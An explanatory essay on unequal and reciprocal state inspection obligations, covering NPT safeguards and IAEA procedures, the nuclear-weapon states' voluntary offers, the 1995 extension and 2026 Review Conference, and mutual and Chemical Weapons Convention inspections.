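# Unequal and Reciprocal Inspection Obligations Between States, and Whether They Are Seen as Legitimate

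## What makes an inspection obligation unequal, and what makes it legitimate?

An inspection obligation is a state's duty to let outsiders check, on its territory, whether it is keeping an agreement, and to make the declarations that allow the check. Some agreements put the same duty on every party, while others require close inspection of some states and exempt others. For example, Iran must open its Russian-designed reactor at the Bushehr power plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that inspects nuclear material under agreements with states. Russia has similar reactors but is not obliged to open them. The duty does not lapse easily. The IAEA (2026) told its governing board that it stopped all fieldwork in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict there, and returned a few months later for a routine inspection at Bushehr.

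### Two classes of state

The difference comes from the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union (now Russia) in 1949, the United Kingdom in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has or once had nuclear weapons. Because the cutoff date is fixed, no government can now change its class. India does not qualify as a nuclear-weapon state because its first explosion was in 1974. South Africa dismantled its own weapons programme before joining the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

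Article II applies only to the non-nuclear-weapon states, which promise not to make nuclear weapons, receive them or seek help in making them. Article III obliges the same states to accept safeguards, meaning the IAEA's accounting, monitoring and inspection, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them, but the treaty does not require inspections to check that they comply.

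Article IV in effect offers something in return. It confirms the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and requires those with the technology to co-operate in spreading its uses. Article VI binds every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, though people often describe it as the five's side of the bargain. Only the five have arsenals that the treaty recognises. Article VI sets no deadline and gives nobody a right to inspect progress.

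The exemption is not total in practice. Liou's *Legally bound*, a 2022 IAEA explainer, notes that the NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to conclude any safeguards agreement, but all five have volunteered lists of facilities that the IAEA may choose to inspect.

### What the inspectors do

Article III requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement. By the end of 2025, 182 states had one in force, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the IAEA's annual safeguards statement. These agreements follow the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which sets out a system closer to a financial audit than to a police search.

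The state first declares all its nuclear material that falls under safeguards in a report to the IAEA, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also supplies design information for each facility, which for a new facility must come before any nuclear material arrives. Mines and ore-processing plants are not covered; the full procedures begin once the material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The state runs its own national accounting system, and the IAEA checks the results with independent measurements.

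The accounts work by dividing facilities into zones, which the model text calls material balance areas. For each zone and each period:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock as measured*

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. The books should show 520 kg. If the physical count finds 518 kg, then 2 kg are unaccounted for. The difference may only be measurement error, and the IAEA has to give the limits of accuracy along with the figure.

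The amount of missing material that would matter depends on the type of material. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* lists the IAEA's "significant quantities", the approximate amounts that might be enough to make a bomb, as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of that size within a month if the material is classed as unirradiated, which includes plutonium already separated from spent reactor fuel, and within three months if it is still inside irradiated fuel. For low-enriched uranium, which would take much more work to turn into a bomb, the goal is a year.

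Inspectors can't watch the material all the time, so they leave seals and cameras behind. If a seal is broken or the recording has a gap, they know that somebody may have moved something between visits. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), in 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 checks in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

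IAEA inspectors make ad hoc inspections to check the state's first declaration, later changes to it, and material crossing a border. In routine inspections they compare the records with the material, and may go only to the records and to "strategic points" agreed in advance. The IAEA usually gives a week's notice, or 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and it may carry out some routine inspections without notice. If the state's information doesn't satisfy the IAEA, it can ask for a special inspection, which may include other places, but it must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. If the matter is urgent, the IAEA's Board of Governors can call on the state to act without delay.

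For two decades, inspectors under this system looked almost entirely at what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they uncovered a large undeclared weapons programme in Iraq. In 1995 the Board reaffirmed that the agreements cover whether declarations are complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it approved an optional Additional Protocol that gives the IAEA more information and wider access to check this.

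### Rule, burden and control

"Unequal" can mean at least three things here, and complaints about the NPT tend to mix them.

A rule is itself unequal when its text gives different duties to different classes of state. Articles II and III are the standard case. Reading the treaty is enough to establish this kind of inequality.

The burden is unequal when the same duty demands more of some states than of others. All non-nuclear-weapon states take on the same basic undertaking, but the model agreement caps routine inspection by type of facility. Each reactor adds a sixth of an inspector-year (50 days) to the state's annual maximum. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the maximum is at least one and a half inspector-years (450 days). The IAEA may do less than these maximums. Still, a state that enriches its own uranium beyond that level will be inspected far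 more than a state that buys finished fuel, and it has more industrial secrets to protect. The model agreement makes some allowance for this by letting a state ask the IAEA to examine sensitive designs on the state's own premises instead of taking copies away. There are smaller inequalities too. Reports must normally be in English, French, Russian or Spanish, so some governments have to pay for translation.

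Control can be unequal in who inspects, who judges and who can contest a finding. The choice of inspectors is fairly even-handed. Inspectors are IAEA staff, and if a state objects to anyone the IAEA proposes to send, the IAEA must propose someone else. If a state keeps refusing, the Board takes up the matter. Judgment is more lopsided. Of the Board's 35 member governments, 13 hold seats as the most advanced in nuclear technology, and the IAEA's full membership elects the other 22. The Board decides whether a state has broken its agreement and can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five nuclear-weapon states.

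An inspected state can take part when the IAEA's Board discusses a question about its agreement, and it can bring most disputes to a three-member tribunal whose decisions bind both sides. But under the model agreement, the state cannot use the tribunal to challenge the most important finding, a conclusion by the Board that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted.

In June 2026 France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States told the Board that Iran had deepened its non-compliance since the Board's finding against it a year earlier (FCDO, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). Three of those four governments have no NPT duty to accept safeguards themselves. That doesn't make the charge wrong, but a state in Iran's position can object to who is making it, even if it thinks the inspectors are competent and the evidence is sound.

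The three are worth separating because they need different remedies. If the five nuclear-weapon states put all their civil reactors under full safeguards, most of the inequality in the inspection rule would disappear, but the Board and the Security Council would work as before. Changing the treaty is even harder. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs approval from a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party then on the IAEA Board, any one of which can block it.

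### Six ways to allocate inspections

The NPT's method is one of several, and the methods differ in why a state has to let inspectors in.

| Kind of inspection | Why the state must accept it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | The other party accepts the same from it | US and Soviet visits to each other's missile sites under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty |
| Uniform | One set of rules, usually applied by an international body, binds every party | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
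| Status-based | It belongs to a certain legal class, whatever it is doing | NPT safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states |
| Activity-based | It does or holds a certain thing, whoever it is | Higher inspection ceilings for plants that handle plutonium |
| Supplier-imposed | A seller makes inspection a condition of supply | Safeguards on nuclear exports under NPT Article III(2) |
| Imposed | It has lost a war, or faces sanctions or the threat of force | Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War |

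Real agreements combine these. Under NPT safeguards, a state's status determines whether it owes the duty, and its activity determines how much inspection follows. The export condition in Article III(2) also depends on status. It forbids every party to sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards, but puts no such condition on sales to the five nuclear-weapon states.

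The line between inspections required by a supplier and inspections imposed on a state is also less sharp than it looks in a table. A government can in principle refuse a reactor sale, whereas Iraq in 1991 could not refuse the Security Council, which gave the IAEA short-notice access to any place the agency suspected. But a state with no other source of fuel may also feel it has little choice.

### Legitimacy and compliance

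So far this only describes who owes what to whom, not whether the inspected states ought to accept these obligations or whether they believe they ought to. People use the word "legitimacy" for both.

Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those whom a rule binds, that it deserves obedience. A government with that belief has a reason to comply beyond any reward or penalty. Normative legitimacy is whether the rule does deserve obedience. Evidence about governments can, at least in principle, establish perceived legitimacy, but normative legitimacy has to be settled by an argument about fairness, such as whether a state's consent is enough or whether an unequal duty is justified if it makes nuclear war less likely. A government may think a rule is proper even though it exploits that government, or resent a rule that a disinterested observer would defend. Perceived legitimacy depends on the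 beliefs of the states under the duty, so if the five exempt governments are content with the NPT's division, that is very weak evidence of either kind of legitimacy.

Whether a government complies with inspection rules is a poor guide to whether it thinks they are fair. A government that considers the treaty's two classes of state unjust may still keep every rule because it doesn't want a bomb and does want foreign help with its reactors. The Department of Energy's booklet presents that help as a benefit of joining the treaty and bringing a safeguards agreement into force. Another government may think a rule fair but break it because it fears a neighbour, or fail to meet it through neglect. At the end of 2025, three non-nuclear-weapon parties had still not brought into force the safeguards agreement that Article III requires, although the treaty allows only 18 months from the start of negotiations.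 A small state with no reactors and few government lawyers could miss that deadline without objecting to the treaty.

Iran's beliefs about the legitimacy of inspection are especially hard to infer from its behaviour. The IAEA attributed the halt in its fieldwork in February 2026 to the military conflict. The four governments that addressed the Board in June accepted that safety concerns had played a part, but argued that Iran lets inspectors in when it suits Iran. Danger, concealment and resentment at unequal treatment would each keep inspectors out, and more than one of them may be doing so.

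The IAEA's annual results also don't show whether states see the inspection system as legitimate. El Balad reports that, for 2025, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 states. It would have reached the same conclusion whether those governments thought the system was just or merely found it easy to live with.

Governments' statements are somewhat better evidence, but a government risks little by making a speech, and one that wants concessions has good reason to call a rule unfair. A government's choices are more informative when they harm its own interests. If it turns down an inspection it is free to refuse, loses trade or goodwill as a result, and gives inequality as its reason, the grievance is probably at least part of the explanation, though the government may also have had something to hide.

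## Why did most states accept nuclear inspections that five powers can avoid?

Some of the strongest objections to unequal inspection came from allies of the United States. In the 1960s West Germany, Japan and Italy were building civil nuclear industries and expected to compete with American and British firms for reactor and fuel orders. Under the NPT, inspectors would visit their plants but not their competitors'. All three eventually joined, as did nearly every other state. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists 191 parties, counting North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal is still legally disputed.

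### The argument over Article III

Part of the allies' complaint was about money. A plant under inspection has to keep its books in the form the IAEA wants, stop work for physical counts and accommodate inspectors. Plant owners also feared that inspectors would learn industrial secrets and that these would reach competitors. Powell (2002), then US secretary of state, recalled the worries about higher costs and the exposure of proprietary information in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. Status mattered too, because West Germany and Japan had economies about the same size as Britain's and France's, and the treaty would put them in a lower class for as long as it lasted.

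West Germany and Italy had a further difficulty because they belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which already inspected civil plants in all its member states, including France. If the IAEA took over, they would move from a system that treated them as France's equals to one that exempted France. The Soviet Union did not want Euratom to be the only inspector, because Western allies would then be inspecting each other.

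The first American draft, in August 1965, tried to get around this by asking parties to co-operate with safeguards run by the IAEA or an "equivalent" system, but this did not satisfy Moscow. Two years later the superpowers presented identical drafts of the treaty with Article III left blank, and they did not fill it in until the following January. The final text requires agreements with the IAEA, but lets states conclude them "either individually or together with other States". It also requires the IAEA to avoid hampering the parties' economic and technological development.

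Euratom's non-nuclear members used the first of these clauses to negotiate as a group. According to the IAEA, their joint agreement dates from April 1973 and entered into force in February 1977. Euratom kept its own inspectors under the agreement, and the IAEA both checks their work and makes its own measurements. West Germany and Italy signed the NPT in 1969 but did not ratify it until 1975. Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976. These delays suggest that the three states wanted to see the inspection terms before committing themselves, though each also had domestic opponents to win over.

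President Lyndon Johnson also tried to answer the complaint in December 1967, while Article III was still blank. He said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". As Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) recounts, he promised to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer the same month, and the other three nuclear-weapon states eventually followed with narrower ones.

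Powell called Johnson's offer "critical" to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan. He had a reason to stress this, since he was recommending that the Senate approve a similar new agreement. But the claim is plausible because the offer directly addressed those countries' commercial complaint while the superpowers still needed their support.

### How a voluntary offer works

In a voluntary offer agreement, the state makes the first and last decisions. *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, an explainer from Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, describes the British version, which works roughly as follows.

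1. The government offers a list of facilities. Britain offers the material and facilities in its civil nuclear fuel cycle.
2. It reports on them. The regulator sends the IAEA accounting reports and basic design information for every facility on offer, including those that no inspector will ever visit.
3. The IAEA selects the facilities where it wants to apply safeguards. It has no duty to select any particular one.
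4. At the selected facilities, inspectors check the accounts and the material much as they would in a non-nuclear-weapon state.
5. The government can remove a facility or withdraw material from the agreement for reasons of national security.

A clean inspection result shows less in a nuclear-weapon state than in a country with a comprehensive agreement. In the latter, the IAEA checks that nothing has gone from civil use into weapons, but a nuclear-weapon state can lawfully withdraw material from safeguards for military use if it follows the procedure. According to El Balad, the IAEA concluded for 2025 that the safeguarded material in selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow.

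Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) quotes a more specific statement for 2022, in which the IAEA said there had been no withdrawals from the selected facilities in France, Russia and the United Kingdom. The IAEA did not say the same about China or the United States, which suggests, but does not prove, that one or both had made withdrawals.

### The five offers compared

The American and British offers are the broadest, covering all civil facilities with an exception for national security. France, Russia and China offer only the facilities they choose to list. Each of the five has also concluded an Additional Protocol, but these differ even more, mainly in whether they allow complementary access. In other countries, the IAEA uses this access to visit places outside the routine inspection points and look for undeclared activity.

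The table combines these terms with the facilities the IAEA had under safeguards in 2024, as listed in Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear policy (2026).

| State | Offer in force since | Scope of the offer | Complementary access | Under safeguards in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1980 | All civil facilities, except for national security | Yes, close to the standard terms, except for national security | 1 storage facility |
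| United Kingdom | 2020, replacing an earlier agreement | All civil facilities, except for national security | Yes, but limited | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage facilities |
| France | 1981 | Facilities that France lists | Yes, but limited | 1 fuel fabrication plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant |
| Russia | 1985 | Facilities that Russia lists | None | 1 storage facility |
| China | 1989 | Facilities that China lists | None | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant |

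The British date is recent because Britain left Euratom when it left the European Union and needed a new agreement. Euratom still inspects French civil plants whether or not the IAEA selects them, so France avoids less inspection than it appears to in the table.

The American protocol comes closest to what other states accept, and the United States was the first of the five to host a complementary access visit. But the protocol includes what Powell's submission to the Senate calls the National Security Exclusion, which lets the United States withhold any information or refuse any visit that would expose activities of direct national security significance. The United States alone decides when the exclusion applies. It can also use managed access on the same ground, for instance by shrouding equipment before inspectors enter. Other states can manage access to protect commercial secrets or information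 that would help someone build a bomb, but they can't invoke national security in this way.

The submission acknowledges that the United States will have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some of them at civil sites, and that the IAEA knows and accepts this. Complementary access in the United States therefore can't establish that nothing is hidden there. The stated purposes of this access were to help the IAEA develop its methods for use elsewhere and to show again that the United States was not seeking a commercial advantage.

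This second offer repeated the pattern of 1967. While governments were negotiating the standard protocol in the 1990s, many non-nuclear-weapon states urged the United States, its strongest proponent, to accept it too. The United States agreed and signed in June 1998. Powell argued that this helped persuade many others to sign early, and 61 states had signed by the end of March 2002. However, the American protocol did not take effect until January 2009, more than ten years after New Zealand's entered into force in September 1998.

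### Ten facilities

In 2024, the IAEA had ten facilities under safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states. It carried out checks that year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations worldwide. The five states' share was under 1 percent, although they have a large part of the world's nuclear industry.

That percentage somewhat exaggerates the gap because the world total includes minor sites with little nuclear material, a problem that comparing individual countries avoids. In 2019, Ukraine had 38 facilities under safeguards, the United Kingdom had 3 and the United States had 1, according to an annex by the IAEA (2020). India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. In Hiroshima Prefecture's latest figures, Pakistan had 10 facilities under safeguards and India had 16, more than the five powers combined.

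The number of facilities open to inspection doesn't show how closely the IAEA inspects each one. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in the five powers, but France and Britain publish their own figures. British regulators counted 37 IAEA inspections in their latest reporting year. France had 17 facilities open to regular IAEA inspection in 2024, and inspectors visited three of them: the reprocessing plant at La Hague, the Georges Besse enrichment plant and a plant at Marcoule that makes fuel containing plutonium. They made ten visits, which took 61 person-days in total (a person-day is one inspector working for one day).

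France's total for all three plants is small compared with the maximum that the model agreement allows for a single plutonium plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state, which is at least 450 person-days a year. Actual inspections may fall below that maximum, so it doesn't show how much more inspection a comparable Japanese plant receives.

### Why the IAEA selects so few

The IAEA could select many more facilities for inspection under the existing offers, particularly the American and British ones. It doesn't, mainly because inspections cost money and most of the additional ones would reveal very little.

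Inspectors who accounted for every gram of uranium at an American fuel plant would learn almost nothing about how many weapons the United States could build, because it already has nuclear weapons and may lawfully keep other material outside safeguards. In a country without weapons, the same result would help rule out the diversion of material that could give it a first bomb.

The calculation would change if the IAEA safeguarded all civil material in the five, because it could then verify that none was going to weapons. But this would be expensive. After President Bill Clinton proposed a treaty in 1993 to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, the IAEA estimated internally that covering all civil material in the five would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. Arms Control Wonk also cites a 1996 estimate by Brookhaven National Laboratory in the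 United States that covering about 875 locations in the five, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days a year, over four times the 8,200 that the IAEA then required. These estimates are old, and better remote monitoring might lower the cost, but probably not by enough to make it trivial.

For the 12 years to 2009, when Mohamed ElBaradei led the IAEA, its policy was to add safeguards in the five only for a specific benefit or if a government would pay. Most of the exceptions had a sponsor of some kind:

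- The United States paid the IAEA to verify the dilution of highly enriched uranium and to safeguard material it no longer needed for defence.
- Russia made safeguards a condition of supplying an enrichment plant to China.
- Some commercial contracts for reprocessing required safeguards on plutonium in France and Britain.

None of these was chosen to even out the burden on competing industries.

The states that complain about the exemption have also been reluctant to fund its removal. Arms Control Wonk found in 2013 that most of the advanced members, and the developing countries with little to safeguard, did not want a large increase in the safeguards budget. Voluntary contributions filled part of the gap, and the United States and other nuclear-weapon states were leading contributors. One member of the IAEA's Board objected that this threatened the agency's impartiality and independence.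 If the five paid for more inspections of themselves, the inspection rule might become more equal, but they might also gain more influence over the inspectors.

### Did the offers answer the complaint?

They did so only in part, measured against Johnson's words. The United States opened its civil facilities to selection, but American reactors and fuel plants still operate without IAEA inspectors, while their competitors in Germany and Japan have them. When a state making such an offer reports on every eligible facility, as Britain does, its industry shares some of the paperwork but avoids most of the disruption.

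The offers could not remove the fear of industrial espionage. Sending inspectors to American plants as well would be fairer, but it would expose American secrets without protecting anyone else's. The limits in the safeguards agreements were more useful, because they require the IAEA to protect commercial secrets and to request only the information it needs.

I think the offers worked mainly as evidence of good faith.

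By volunteering its own civil plants for inspection, the United States suggested that it did not believe inspection would ruin them. The offer sent this signal even though the IAEA seldom chose American facilities, because it could have chosen almost any civil one. The offer also demanded little of the United States, since American officials could guess that an agency with a small budget would spend it elsewhere.

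The offers did not end the complaint. In 2010 the NPT's parties called by consensus for wider safeguards in the five, but the text refers to voluntary agreements and the availability of IAEA resources, so it obliged no one to act. In 2013 the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group that includes Germany and Japan, again asked for more safeguards in the five to reduce the discrimination. Non-aligned countries, a large bloc of mostly developing states, went further in 2023 and 2025 and demanded comprehensive safeguards in the five.

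Arms Control Wonk judged that most non-nuclear-weapon states cared far more about disarmament than about equal inspection, and that expanding safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states would probably not persuade states resisting other non-proliferation measures to accept them. If so, ending the five powers' exemption from inspection would leave the main grievance, over disarmament, unresolved.

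### What else made the treaty acceptable

Johnson's offer can't explain why countries without a nuclear industry joined, since they had no competitors to worry about. A stronger reason was that the treaty also binds their neighbours. A government that fears a nuclear-armed neighbour more than the American arsenal gets something valuable in return for admitting inspectors.

Allies of the United States had another reason to accept inspections. West Germany relied on American protection through NATO, and Japan through its 1960 security treaty, so they had less need for a bomb of their own and a quarrel with Washington over the NPT was riskier for them. Non-aligned states had no comparable guarantee. In June 1968 the UN Security Council welcomed promises by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to seek immediate Council action if anyone threatened a non-nuclear-weapon party with nuclear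 weapons. Each of the three could veto such action, so the promise was weaker than an alliance. States were still disputing assurances of this kind in 1995.

Access to civil nuclear technology was also part of the exchange. Because of the export condition in Article III(2), a country that imported a reactor could expect inspectors there whether or not it joined the treaty. Joining extended inspections to the rest of its nuclear programme, but gave it a claim to co-operation under Article IV. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, whose members object to the five powers' exemption, defended this arrangement in its 2025 working paper, insisting that states outside the treaty accept comprehensive safeguards before they receive nuclear exports.

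The promise of disarmament in Article VI is harder to value, because the five powers have never completed their disarmament. The non-aligned group says in its paper that efforts against proliferation must run in parallel with disarmament, and that extra safeguards measures must not harm the rights of states that have already renounced nuclear weapons. On this view, states accepted an unequal rule on the understanding that the inequality would be temporary.

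### The 1995 extension

The original treaty gave non-nuclear-weapon states some leverage over that promise. Italy and others had opposed a treaty with no end date. Under Article X, a majority of the parties would decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

According to Steinberg's *Middle East Peace and the NPT Extension Decision* (1996), the result looked uncertain in early 1995, when some American officials counted 80 to 100 states in favour of extending the treaty indefinitely, around the majority needed. Fourteen non-aligned states led by Indonesia wanted renewable 25-year terms, linked to a nuclear test ban and progress on disarmament. Egypt was campaigning against a different inequality. Israel had stayed outside the treaty and kept its Dimona reactor free of safeguards, and Egypt threatened to withhold its support unless that changed.

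The United States pressed hard for the permanent option. A senior American diplomat reportedly warned Egypt that members of Congress had raised the possibility of reviewing its $2.2 billion in annual aid. An adviser to Egypt's president dismissed the idea, so it is unclear how much the threat influenced Egypt. American envoys also reminded Gulf governments how much their security depended on Washington.

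On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely by acclamation, and adopted accompanying documents that included a compromise on the Middle East. Acclamation spared reluctant governments from recording a vote, so it is poor evidence that they thought the arrangement fair. They did give up the ability to make the treaty's survival depend on disarmament at regular intervals. They could still withdraw, which few wanted to do, or refuse new obligations, which was much easier.

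### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their most recent conference, in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, ended without an agreed document, as did the 2015 and 2022 conferences. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that the last agreed text is from 2010.

Iran was the most visible obstacle to consensus. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and also objected that the final draft no longer included a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not ask the meeting to decide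 on the document.

In the 1960s, the complaint about double standards was that inspected states carried a burden their competitors escaped. Iran and some other states later stressed that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked facilities that a non-nuclear-weapon state had placed under safeguards. Their complaint was that accepting inspection did not protect a state from attack by countries largely exempt from inspection. Many other governments, including Western ones, focused instead on Iran's conduct and wanted the conference to express concern that the IAEA's Board had found Iran in breach of its own agreement, a complaint that can be valid alongside Iran's.

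The president changed the draft significantly in search of a text that everyone could accept. According to *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a blog post that compares the successive drafts, the first noted grave concerns about attacks on Iranian facilities and asked for "maximum restraint". The last dropped Iran's name from that passage but strongly urged all parties to refrain from attacking peaceful nuclear facilities. The first draft also called a comprehensive agreement combined with an Additional Protocol the "enhanced verification standard" for states that have both. The last draft left this out and described adopting the protocol as a voluntary, sovereign decision, which is the position of many non-aligned states.

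The basic duty to accept safeguards survived these revisions. The final draft put the passage on Iran in brackets to mark it as disputed, but not the paragraph reaffirming the IAEA's authority to verify compliance. This is evidence that the collapse was not a rejection of inspection itself.

Observers disagree about whether the deadlock at the 11th NPT Review Conference came from one dispute or from broader divisions. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) attributes it to a single regional issue, Iran, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Jiji Press blamed differences over disarmament. Hanson (2026), writing before the outcome was known, described a growing sense of grievance among non-nuclear-weapon states, especially in the Global South, against nuclear-weapon states they see as neglecting their treaty duties. Viet said that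 the passage on Iran was a very important reason but that more than one section had caused difficulty.

The drafts give Hanson's account some support. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators also removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on replacing New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February. So even a successful conference would have placed few demands on the two largest nuclear powers. The conference's failure did not release any other state from its safeguards agreement, and inspections continue on the same terms.

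## Does the Chemical Weapons Convention inspect every state alike?

The simplest way to avoid two classes of state is for two governments to inspect each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did so under the 1987 *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same outside a Hercules plant in Utah. Both sides also had the same yearly quota of short-notice visits to listed missile sites, initially 20.

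The Soviet team in Utah got the same access as the American team at Votkinsk, though it probably had less to find out. Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so the Americans needed to tell the two apart. The Utah plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, an American missile that the treaty abolished.

Reciprocity also gives each side an obvious way to retaliate, which is to refuse inspections on its own territory. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this ended inspections under New START. Russia halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023. Neither government could then check the other's warheads on site.

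Mutual inspection becomes unworkable among many states. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, or 18,528 possible pairs, and most of these governments could not staff an inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that the parties inspect each other in 95 percent of the bilateral cases. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international body about ten times as often as bilateral ones do.

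### One set of rules

The convention took effect in April 1997. It forbids every party to make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires any party that has them to destroy them. It has no special category like the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties.

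A new party has 30 days to declare any stockpiles and weapons plants, along with the civil plants that make or use certain chemicals. The convention sorts those chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how useful they are as weapons and how little peaceful use they have. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk, because some of those plants could switch to making weapons.

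Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if somebody uses it to kill or harm people through its toxicity, even if it is not listed in the schedules. In 2026 five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. The head of the OPCW replied that the ban would cover such a use whether the toxin came from a frog or a laboratory (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

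The table sets the main thresholds for routine inspection beside the statement's count of industry inspections in 2025.

| Category | Example | Yearly amount that opens a plant to routine inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, sulphur mustard | Generally over 100 g; no state may hold more than 1 tonne in all | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Over 10 tonnes for most chemicals | 49 |
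| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Over 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Bulk organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes for most | 130 |

### Who gets inspected most

Under the convention's rules, the heaviest inspection burden fell on the two strongest military powers, Russia and the United States. Of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent that parties declared, Russia held some 40,000 and the United States nearly 28,000, together about 94 percent. Inspectors had to monitor the destruction on site, so OPCW teams worked in shifts at seven Russian and nine American locations while the plants there ran. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Only six other parties ever declared a stockpile. Under the NPT, by contrast, the states with the largest arsenals receive the fewest inspections.

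The remaining inspections of this kind still take place where chemical weapons are or once were. Inspectors made their final visit to the American destruction plant at Blue Grass, Kentucky, in October 2025. Over the next few months they visited a converted weapons plant in Russia and another in Iraq, and carried out seven inspections in China, where Japan is still destroying munitions that its army abandoned.

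Industry inspections are spread unevenly too. The 200 inspections in 2025 took place in 39 countries, a fifth of the membership. Most of the other members have few or no plants above the thresholds, so the uneven spread is not in itself a sign of favouritism.

The ceiling on inspections is harder to defend as equal treatment. For Schedule 3 and other chemical plants combined, the convention limits each country to three inspections a year plus 5 percent of its declared sites, with a maximum of 20. A country with 40 sites can receive up to 5 inspections a year, or one for every eight sites, while a country with 1,000 sites can receive up to 20, or one for every fifty. The formula is the same for every country, but it shields plant owners from inspection more in a large chemical industry than in a small one.

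Governments have also argued for years about which plants the OPCW should visit. Western states wanted more inspections in the fourth category because a flexible modern plant is easier to convert to weapons production than one built for a single product. China, India and other developing countries wanted inspectors to concentrate on Schedules 1 and 2 because those chemicals are more dangerous. Both positions are reasonable, but each would also have sent more inspectors to other countries than to those proposing it.

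### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine inspections only reach places that a state has declared. For everything else the convention has the challenge inspection, which one party can demand on the territory of another. Article IX and the Verification Annex set out the procedure:

1. The accusing state names a location, declared or not, and the rule that it suspects the other state of breaking.
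2. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 elected governments, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Three-quarters of all its members must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. If they don't, it goes ahead.
3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach its border. It can't refuse them, but it can argue about the exact perimeter of the site. It must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival, and in the meantime they can check vehicles leaving.
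4. The team has up to 84 hours on the site, unless both sides agree to more, and then reports to the Council.

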